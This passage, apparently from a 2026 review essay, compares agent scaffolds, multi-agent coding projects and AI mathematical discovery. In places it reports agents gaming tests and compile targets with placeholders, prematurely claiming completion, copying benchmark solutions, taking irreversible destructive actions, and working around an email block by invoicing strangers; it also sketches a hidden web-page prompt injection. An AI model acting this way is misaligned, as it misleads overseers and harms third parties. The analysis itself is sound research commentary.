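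Some researchers take the later fall for granted. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) leaves out models trained for long reasoning, on the grounds that they already do internally part of what planning scaffolds do externally. The ReAcTree results suggest that this is only partly true, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14B model trained to reason at length, completed 33% of the tasks in the loop with both memories and 49% in the tree.

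### Why the designs overlap

A ReAct agent acts step by step, but one of its thoughts can contain an entire plan. The agent on the errand could begin by writing "pudding first, then juice, then the coffee table," and every later prompt would include that sentence. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* shows that an agent acting step by step can, in principle, match the same model planning everything in advance. It could do so simply by writing the plan first and then following it. Many coding agents also keep a plan in a to-do file, which they reread as they work.

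Plan-and-execute agents often use a ReAct loop for each step, and a planner that rewrites its list of steps after every action is close to a ReAct loop with long thoughts. The two designs differ by degree, in how often the plan changes and how strictly the scaffold enforces it.

ReAct and ReAcTree also differ in what the model reads. A ReAct prompt contains the whole record, including every failed attempt, and models tend to make more mistakes when the record already contains some. An agent in ReAcTree sees only its own subgoal and its own record. The agent looking for the juice may therefore have no represented end goal, even though the tree above it does. This is a small example of the moderate view, in which local workers operate inside a system that keeps track of the goal. But the shorter, cleaner prompt could also produce an improvement that looks like the effect of planning.

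The designs also use different amounts of computation. On the harder AppWorld tasks, Qwen3.5-9B used about 449,000 tokens per task with the goal stack and 223,000 without it, but it solved so many more tasks with the stack that it used fewer tokens per success. On the science experiments, it used about 70% more tokens per success with the stack. On 19 tasks that ReAcTree and the loop both completed with a 70B model, ReAcTree averaged 75 decisions and 199 seconds, compared with 60 decisions and 109 seconds for the loop.

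### Choosing a design and testing it fairly

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends ReAct for exploratory work in which each result determines the next step. It recommends plan-and-execute for well-defined tasks with familiar tools, especially if some steps can run at the same time, and suggests combining the two by using a loop within each step of a broad plan. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend ReAct for simple tasks and plan-and-execute for complex ones. The AppWorld and SWE-bench results count against this division, since the loop did better on tasks that need many dependent steps. It seems to matter more whether the planner has the facts it needs when it writes the plan, which it doesn't if, for example, it can't see what is inside a house's closed cupboards.

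Tree-structured plans suit jobs that divide into separate parts with several ways to do each, if the model is strong enough to manage the tree. Lookahead is worthwhile when steps are hard to undo and the world model is accurate for at least a few steps.

A fixed plan also has a security advantage. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. A ReAct loop might follow it, because it chooses its next action after reading the page. Del Rosario and colleagues point out that if the agent finishes its plan before opening the page, the page can't add a step, though it can still corrupt the content of a later email. But a fixed plan also prevents the agent from responding to useful surprises.

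In the date-library migration, a sensible combination would be a short written order for the shared files, whose repairs affect one another, and a plain loop for the independent failures. To find out whether the written order helps, an engineer would have to change nothing else. Published scores rarely allow this, because they mix the scaffold with the model, the prompts, the step limits and the cost caps, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) explains. A cleaner experiment would run several versions of the agent with the same model, tools, examples and token budget, and one attempt per task:

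- a plain loop that may spend the planner's share of the tokens on extra thinking;
- a loop with its own plan in the prompt;
- a loop with a plan from an unrelated migration, in case any list of steps makes the model more orderly;
- an enforced plan, with the full record in the prompt;
- the same enforced plan, with a fresh prompt for each step.

If the enforced plan does better only with fresh prompts, at least part of the improvement comes from the shorter record. If the unrelated plan helps as much as the right one, the content of the plan doesn't matter.

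All versions would also need the same internet access, because a scaffold with a web tool could easily be mistaken for a better planner. In an earlier round of tests, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 tasks it appeared to solve. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

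The experiment would also have to be large. If about half the runs succeed, reliably detecting a five-point difference takes roughly 1,600 independent tasks per version, though fewer if every version attempts the same tasks. ReAcTree's 30-point lead is large enough to detect with 100 tasks. The goal stack added only 1.4 points for GPT-4o on the harder AppWorld tasks, or six tasks out of 417, which could easily be chance.

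## What finished the multi-day software projects

A fair comparison of scaffolds takes hundreds of runs, and few people would pay to repeat a project that costs thousands of dollars per run. Most evidence about the longest software projects therefore comes from developers' accounts of single runs. Two of these accounts, from early 2026, seem to conflict on whether a team of agents needs a planner.

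### A compiler without a coordinator

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that Nicholas Carlini ran as a researcher at Anthropic. He had 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, write a compiler for the language C from scratch. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can carry out. This one had to be good enough to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

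The scaffold was a short program in an endless loop. Whenever a session ended, the loop started a new one with the same prompt, which stated the problem and told the agent to break it into small pieces, decide what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. Each session went roughly like this:

1. The agent starts with no memory of earlier sessions, copies the project and reads the progress notes that other agents have left.
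2. It picks a task and puts a small text file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement," in a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control system accepts only one claim, and the other agent has to pick again.
3. It does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, submits its own and deletes the file.

Carlini used no coordinating agent and no procedure for managing high-level goals. Agents usually took what he calls the "next most obvious" problem. A few had standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

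Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because an agent that relies on a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. He kept their output to a few lines so that it wouldn't fill the prompt. Agents also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something, and different agents got different samples, so together they covered all the tests. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop this.

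After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. This is good evidence for the moderate view, in which the system holds the end goal and the model chooses the next step. It doesn't support the strong view, because every session's prompt stated the problem and the tests specified much of the finished result.

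### One task that 16 agents couldn't share

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile. But compiling the kernel was one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

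To solve this, Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. His new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled by the agents' compiler contained no fault. If it didn't, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. If one file among 1,000 were miscompiled, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in about ten attempts. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, a small case of interacting subgoals, and finding them took a further search.

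The model and the loop stayed the same, and the main change was in the feedback. This part of the project comes closest to a controlled experiment, and it suggests that the agents had stalled because they lacked a local measure of progress, not because they lacked a plan. But it was Carlini who noticed the stall and designed the split, and the split worked because a correct C compiler already existed. A project to build something new has no such reference. A single agent might also have got through the kernel's bugs one by one, since the stall came from many agents doing the same work.

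### Planners above workers

Three weeks before Carlini's account appeared, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported the opposite experience at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Agents of equal standing coordinated through one shared file, where each claimed tasks and recorded its progress. They held locks on the file too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three.

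A version without locks was more robust, but the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem. The work went on for long periods without progress. If nothing makes hard tasks more attractive, an agent that picks its own tasks can easily look busy without doing them.

Lin then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and wrote tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers each finished one task without considering the whole project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. With this division, the system worked on building a web browser for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code.

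A list of steps had not been enough. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the project began with a single agent that wrote a detailed plan and was repeatedly prompted to "keep going." It lost track of its work and declared success far too early. A later version used several agents and planned everything in advance, a form of plan-and-execute. It had to wait for its slowest worker and couldn't adjust when new problems appeared. Lin next made one lead agent responsible for planning and everything else, but it slept at random, stopped delegating and again claimed to be finished.

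In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole instruction and writes no code. Each worker sends a report, including any concerns and surprises, to the planner that requested the task, and the planner uses it to revise its tasks. Lin removed the judge because the agents followed instructions to completion reasonably well without it. The structure that lasted has an agent that keeps track of the whole goal and replans, and workers below it that know only their own tasks.

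### How good the results were

Carlini lists the compiler's faults himself. The code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version was more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to fix several faults but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs often broke something else. He thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

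*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) reviews the design. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, calls the project real progress but finds nothing new in it. He compares the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The first major change to the code set up the basic architecture all at once, following the standard textbook structure. Later agents could take the next obvious problem partly because they could see from this structure where each piece belonged. The model had learned the structure from decades of compiler engineering, which makes the architecture something close to amortised planning.

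Lattner mainly criticises the agents for optimising to pass tests. For instance, the compiler doesn't read the system's standard header files, which are difficult to process, and instead has built-in versions of the definitions its tests need. He expects it to generalise poorly beyond those tests. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) tested rarely used features of C. The compiler handled many of them but accepted programs it should have rejected, such as ones doing arithmetic on whole data structures. The post attributes this to the model learning from published code, which compiles and so contains none of these errors. Tests made of valid programs would miss the fault too.

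The browser had more basic problems. The pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) got 34 errors when trying to build it and found no version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). A few days later Cursor added build instructions, and Simon Willison (2026) reported that the browser ran (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog entry with the same title as Lin's post). Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons were wrong and a huge plus sign appeared beside one of them.

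Willison (2026) learned in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that an agent had switched off JavaScript while others were still writing the engine for it. Agents had also brought in outside libraries for parts they were perhaps supposed to write themselves. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, quotes a former Mozilla engineer who called the code bloated because two other browser projects do much more with about a million lines each. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive, who wrote only that the browser "kind of works."

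Some of the broken builds were a deliberate trade-off. When Lin required every change to be perfect, one small mistake stopped the whole system, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. He therefore tolerated errors, and says that their rate stayed low and steady. The architecture was a more serious problem. Lin reports that in the first version the agents settled on a design that could not grow into a full browser, which he blames on his instructions. The agents' measures of progress didn't reveal this limitation.

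### Why the two accounts disagree

Nobody has run both designs on the same project with the same model, so the comparison can only suggest why the results differed. Team size doesn't explain the difference, since Cursor's agents of equal standing already struggled in a group of 20, close to Carlini's 16.

Carlini's and Cursor's agents used different kinds of locks. Carlini's agents wrote a separate lock file for each task, and the version-control system settled conflicts. Cursor's agents all competed for one file and had to remember to release it. This difference probably explains the slowdown at Cursor, but not the agents' preference for easy work, which continued without the locks.

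The tests available to each project explain more of the outcome. A C compiler comes with large test suites and a reference program that gives the right answer for any input. Cursor's agents, which were building a browser, had the written web standards, the Rust compiler's errors, and screenshots to compare with a correct image. These are useful, but a slightly wrong screenshot doesn't show which of a thousand features to work on. When told to implement the standards, agents worked in depth on features that pages rarely use. The next failing test in the compiler project was usually worth fixing, while in the browser project somebody first had to decide which features mattered.

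The effect of the tests is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of project. Lattner thinks compilers suit AI unusually well because they consist of cleanly separated layers and either work or don't. Browsers are also well specified, which is why Lin chose one, but they have many more parts that must work together.

The models differed as well. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real program. Lin found that Opus 4.5 stopped early and took shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 stayed focused longer. A stronger model might have done better in Cursor's flat arrangement.

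The browser run also doesn't prove that a hierarchy was necessary. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote a basic browser in 20,000 lines. It displayed Willison's blog correctly except for one missing image. A skilled person chose the direction throughout, so the project had a planner, but it didn't need thousands of agents.

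### Longer and larger runs

The closest real counterpart to the date-library migration took place in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 agents at a time translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, works at Anthropic and used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5. The run would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

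Sumner made the large decisions. He chose to translate everything at once because a gradual change would have needed temporary code to connect the old and new parts, like the wrapper in the migration. He spent three hours with the model writing a translation guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For a while none of the new code worked, so an agent that followed only the number of passing tests would have had no reason to continue. The agents then worked on local repairs, dividing up about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, and two other agents reviewed each repair.

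Sumner watched the run for most of the 11 days and corrected the process when it went wrong. When agents were told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which met the immediate target but did nothing for the end goal. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. The finished program passed the entire existing test suite, though users later found 19 faults, all since repaired. The project shows how much local repairs can accomplish when a person has already chosen the approach and the tests are thorough.

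*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026) describes a project that relied less on supervision. More than 1,000 short-lived agent sessions wrote a C compiler of about 250,000 lines in just over 120 hours, for $44 in model charges. Each agent could propose changes to one part of the project or delegate pieces of it, and only accepted changes entered the permanent record. No agent lasted the whole project, and continuity came from the code itself. The compiler passed one standard test suite completely and most of two others. As in Carlini's project, the model had a familiar kind of program to write and good tests to check it against.

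In the longest run, Claude worked on a web browser for seven weeks, using only the spare capacity of Senko Rašić's $100-a-month subscription. Rašić describes the project in *AI is building me a web browser* (2026). He gave no technical advice, only a list of websites that had to work. In the first days, parallel agents edited the same files and wasted much of their effort on conflicts, so he told them to finish one feature at a time. The agents wrote small tests, ran them in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and copied its behaviour, much as Carlini's agents had used GCC. Rašić now reads websites in the browser, which has about 400,000 lines of code, though it handles complex web applications poorly. He has never looked at the code, so its quality is unknown.

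Developers are more likely to publish a project that worked, and benchmarks show less favorable results. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set 20 very long tasks, with extra checks against shortcuts, and the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave agents chains of 5 to 15 requests, each building on the code the agent had already written. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the 69 chains, and 38 were not solved by any model. An agent that handled each step correctly 85% of the time would complete ten in a row only about 20% of the time, so accumulated errors alone could produce such a score. Poor early design decisions, which Zeng and colleagues also mention, could do the same.

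### Long work without a finish line

Projects in which no test defines the result are less well documented. *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Changkun Ou, 2026) is a practitioner's account, without controls or measurements. Ou ran four agents on a software project for a week. One proposed goals, one wrote code, one tested it and one wrote documentation. The changes became smaller and smaller, until the agents were renaming variables and adjusting the format of log messages. Having an agent to propose goals didn't prevent this, because it chose small improvements to what already existed. It never questioned the original architecture, for example by suggesting that the program run in the cloud.

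Ou then removed agents one by one. With only the strategist and the coder left, the program grew to more than 60,000 lines, and the strategist ordered a full restructuring that broke it. Finally, Ou gave a single agent an empty computer and no goal. Across repeated restarts, Claude always built the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list. After 42 rounds, both programs had become impossible to maintain. Habit was enough to start a project and keep adding to it, but not to finish it well, which is modest evidence against the strong view.

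In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had 72 hours, a computer and $300 to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, and most spent the majority of the time asleep. The end goal was clear and revenue would have measured progress toward it, but revenue stayed at zero, so it didn't show the agents what to do next.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compares kinds of work more directly. Software agents often miss their own mistakes but recover because error messages and tests catch them. Agents that operate ordinary computer programs notice their mistakes but stay stuck without such feedback. Some runs counted as solved included irreversible destructive actions.

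Other 2026 reports describe agents that hit a restriction during long tasks and often worked around it instead of stopping. For example, when email providers blocked one of Bottleneck Labs' agents for spamming, the agent began sending invoices to strangers. Such cases support Soares's claim that skill at long tasks comes with persistence against obstacles. The moderate view can explain them too, since the agents were mostly pursuing goals that people had given them, but only if its defenders accept that keeping a goal in a prompt doesn't make an agent easy to stop.

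## Whether discoveries beyond human examples need search

The agents that wrote compilers and browsers were making kinds of programs that people had written many times before. An imitator has much less to copy when nobody has done the work. Byrnes thinks an AI can find skilful actions either by imitating people or by pursuing consequences, and he expects imitation to be insufficient for such work. Discovery is the long task most likely to need a search guided by outcomes, if any does.

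### Byrnes's closed box

In the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world, running for the equivalent of thousands of years without human input. Humans invented whole sciences and industries under similar conditions between 30,000 BC and today. Byrnes thinks current language models could not make comparable progress.

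The models would have to store what they learned. As in his replies to readers who proposed scaffolds or self-training, Byrnes argues that prompts can't hold entire new fields and that models trained on their own ideas would build on their own mistakes. There would therefore have to be a rule for choosing which ideas go into the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Byrnes concludes that this rule "has to be grounded in consequentialism", meaning that it depends on an objective standard of success, not on the models' opinion.

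He adds that this rule would slowly replace what the models had learned from people. If each century in the box adds as much training material as people had written before the box closed, human writing makes up about 3% of the total after 30 centuries. Byrnes expects the decency that models pick up from human text to fade at the same rate.

The need for some outside standard is the most convincing part of this argument, but a standard of success is different from an end goal. "Keep the theory that predicted the measurement" is a rule about consequences. A community could follow it for millennia without any idea of where its science would end up, just as nobody in 30,000 BC was aiming at modern physics.

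One commenter objected that Byrnes was describing the limits of models that imitate people badly, not of imitation itself, since people have invented new fields and a good enough imitation of them would too. The commenter also wondered whether good notes could make up for a short memory, for example in competent adults who could remember only the past hour but could write everything down. Byrnes thinks that people from a century before linear algebra existed would fail to develop it if each had one hour and left notes for the next, however many people there were, because it takes much longer than an hour to absorb the concepts well enough to add to them.

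The short-lived agents that built Cheng's compiler passed a large project from one session to the next, but every concept in it was already in their training data. Models also read far faster than people, so Byrnes's analogy depends on his claim that models can't absorb unfamiliar concepts from text alone. He offers no measurements to support that claim.

Another commenter replied that developers could continue character training throughout and the models could check new material against their existing values. This is a reasonable reply to the prediction of ruthlessness, but it does not remove the need for a selection rule.

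### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Natural selection is a selection rule that has run for a very long time without a final objective. It partly inspired *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), a paper on evolutionary computation. In this method, a program scores a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of the high scorers and repeats. The score normally measures progress toward the objective, but the paper proposes *novelty search*, which rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones.

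They tried it on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using six distance sensors and a rough compass toward the goal, and the evolutionary program gradually added parts to the network. The usual score was how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. The novelty score was

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where dist is the squared distance between the place where robot x stopped and the place where an earlier robot μᵢ stopped, and the sum covers the k nearest of these places, with k set to 15. If fifteen robots have already stopped in one corner, another that stops there scores almost nothing. A robot that stops in an unvisited corridor scores well, even if the corridor is far from the goal. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to know when to end the search.

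Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, and added a third method that chose parents at random:

| Selection rule | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Progress toward the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the progress score about 56,000.

The hard maze has dead ends that lead toward the goal, while the correct route first leads away from it. A robot stuck at the end of a dead end scores better on progress than one that has just entered the right corridor, so the program keeps copying the stuck robot. Greedy choice fails here as it did before, but with whole populations instead of single steps. The novelty rule stops rewarding the dead end once a few robots have been there. Robots that learn to get around walls reach new places, so the program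 copies them. It also keeps an archive of where earlier robots ended, so it rarely returns to the same places.

The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, with sensors only in its feet. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for the progress score. The best robots walked 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. A robot that begins to swing its legs rhythmically usually falls over, so selecting by the progress score discards a skill that walking requires. More than 40% of the progress runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait.

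When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search using the progress score did so in 2. A robot could now wander into the empty space outside and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search also doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest using an ordinary objective for the final tuning.

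The end goal had some influence on the search through the definition of "different." The researchers compared robots by where they stopped because the task was to reach a place, so they had to know which differences mattered. When they compared robots only by their distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

Novelty search is still search, because it tries tens of thousands of candidates and selects among them by what they did. It therefore doesn't support the idea that well-chosen next steps are enough, but it does show that a search can reach an end goal that plays no part in its scores. For Byrnes's box, "keep whatever is new" would be a poor rule by itself, because there are endless new falsehoods, much as there was endless new ground outside the open maze. Lehman and Stanley propose adding a minimal criterion, like the need for organisms in nature to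 reproduce. An experiment that weeds out false ideas could serve as one. It would ground the box in consequences, as Byrnes requires, but passing a test demands much less than maximising an objective, and his case for expecting ruthlessness depends on maximising.

### How AI found its proofs in 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence about real discovery, since a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. The methods behind them varied widely, and the companies have published only part of each method.

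In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that square grids were close to the best arrangement, and the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as "a straightforward query to a chatbot." The documented method is one model reasoning at length, but the model could have tried and dropped many approaches as it reasoned, which would also be a search.

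In August, OpenAI published proofs of ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that the company did not say how many other problems the model had failed on. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI also did not publish the model's reasoning, and had the model write a reconstruction of how each proof came together. Suchman observed that people use plans afterwards to explain what they did, and the model's reconstructions are weak as evidence for the same reason.

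OpenAI disclosed more with its October release of a broad range of results. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, along with statistics on how many problems it attempted. Three hours is a modest amount of computing, so many new results can evidently be found without a large number of agents.

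The Navier–Stokes problem did get an army. These equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest with a smooth force acting on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

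1. On 1 September, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a famous list with a million-dollar prize for each, and on some easier ones. Different groups received different versions of a problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups had to prove that flows always stay smooth and others that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier question, about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), and answered it. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the others and put the new result in their prompts.
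3. Staff encouraged the groups to take different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them in new prompts.
4. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents finished the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and to verify it.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens. This was explicit search by the whole system, with many parallel attempts and selection among partial results. People did some of the selecting, since staff chose the problem because of the earlier success. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The proof checker was used only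 at the end, so during the search the agents relied on their own reasoning and on code they ran. OpenAI doesn't report what a smaller group, or one agent with more time, would have achieved.

It is also uncertain how far the proof went beyond human work. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the latter of whom works at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to theirs, although OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the answer to the easier question came by a totally different method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that it began after hearing a rumour, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents found an approach that leading experts were also finding,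 which is a great achievement but only slightly beyond what humans had done.

On 4 December, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that a separate run of Lean accepted the central theorem. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, DoNews, 2026) explains that the Lean proof takes a different route from the accompanying papers, which run to about 465 pages. The DoNews article describes both arguments but not how the model found them.

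### What checking adds to imitation

Suppose again that one action in ten is good enough at each of 100 steps, so random choice gets through them all with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Ten thousand parallel attempts would hardly help if someone checked only the finished results. But if each step can be checked before the next begins, the system needs about ten tries per step, or 1,000 in total. With a good check on each step, a model that only proposes likely steps can therefore produce something it would almost never write in one attempt.

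AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is built this way. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any program by running it. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and suggests changes, and the computer scores the results. A database keeps the high scorers along with a variety of other programs, for much the same reason that novelty search rewards difference. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known result in about three quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. When its developers turned off the evolution and always showed the model the original program, the results were worse.

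In AlphaEvolve, a language model suggests local changes to programs. The computer measures each program's score, so the model does not need to predict it, and the system uses the scores to select which programs to keep. This is good evidence that discovery benefits from selection by outcome, and equally good evidence that the part of the system that makes suggestions does not also have to do the selecting.

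Selection can also go wrong without a reliable check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems that called for full proofs in specialised fields. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), only expert review could establish whether the proofs were correct. The company thought at least five of the ten were likely to be correct, but another that it had first believed turned out to be wrong. A system that trained on that proof before anyone noticed the error would have made the kind of mistake that Byrnes expects to accumulate in the box.

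### Choosing the next experiment

Machine-learning research is less tidy than mathematics because each result is a noisy measurement. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test couldn't write code, so it described one experiment at a time and a fixed coding agent ran it. The model then read the results and chose the next experiment. The model had 40 hours on one graphics processor. Most models worked in ReAct, a plain step-by-step loop.

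The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked through the same coding agent, and took the best attempt on each task as the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of computing time to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

This looks like a success for local step choice, but the models appear to have done some lookahead within the reactive scaffold. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The best model closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that noise allows. Jaffe and Sherburn also made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran, and it began to write down numerical predictions in advance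 and list conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain.

The test provides less evidence about work beyond human examples. The researchers classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, counting one as "invented" if it had at least one structural component that did not exist in the literature. None of the submissions met this standard, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions didn't meet it either. Of these, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. Models can evidently beat experts at this kind of research by combining known ideas efficiently, but 40 hours may be too short for anybody to invent much.

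### Whether training on outcomes is still imitation

Byrnes attributes language models' abilities almost entirely to pretraining, which is imitation, but he acknowledges that the training after it is not. A model rewarded for answers that a checker accepts learns from the results of its own attempts. It can come to prefer a step that few people would take, if that step tends to work, so a model trained heavily on outcomes is more than an imitator.

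Such a model need not search when it acts. Suppose a pretrained model finds a certain kind of proof once in a million attempts, and outcome training raises that to once in ten. This is amortised planning: the trying and selecting happen during training, and the model stores the result, as the chess networks did with Stockfish's lookahead. The model may then choose its next step from habit, though no person taught it that habit.

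How much of this happened in the mathematical results is unknown. OpenAI says it was still training the Navier–Stokes model during the project and switched the agents to a newer version partway through, but it doesn't say what the training consisted of. A useful experiment would give the pretrained and fully trained versions the same open problems, the same checker and the same number of attempts. If the pretrained version also found the proofs after, say, a hundred times as many attempts, outcome training would have reduced the number of attempts needed but would not have been necessary for discovery. If it never came close to finding them, Byrnes's view that imitation has a ceiling would gain a good deal of support.

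Byrnes also thinks that learning from failure is part of doing mathematics. When a proof strategy fails, a mathematician becomes less likely to try it on the next similar problem, which Byrnes regards as reinforcement learning in the brain. An agent can do something similar without changing its weights, because its failed attempts stay in the prompt, and OpenAI's staff passed insights from group to group in the same form. This was enough for 88 hours, but Byrnes and his commenter did not settle whether notes could carry such lessons through years of work on unfamiliar concepts.

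### Problems that come with a finish line

For all the mathematical results, people had written down the end goal beforehand. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four precise claims, and proving any one of them would settle it. Erdős's unit-distance problem was simple to explain as well as deep, according to Quanta Magazine. The agents had to find their own methods, but they always knew what would count as a solution, and for many of the results Lean could confirm that they had reached one. Open-ended research rarely has such a clear goal or a way to confirm that it has been met.

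TasteVal gives a rough idea of how much this matters. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring function and the data for checking progress, and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the experts could see the score while they worked. In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden score, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. An agent without a measure of progress can sometimes make one, but it has to guess the end goal to do so.

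Inventing a field is harder still, because there is no hidden score to guess. The people who developed linear algebra had to decide which concepts were worth defining before anyone could state the theorems. TasteVal deliberately leaves out the choice of problems, and at OpenAI people chose them. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that AI can make new discoveries when it has a precise target, but they hardly test whether it can choose its own targets.

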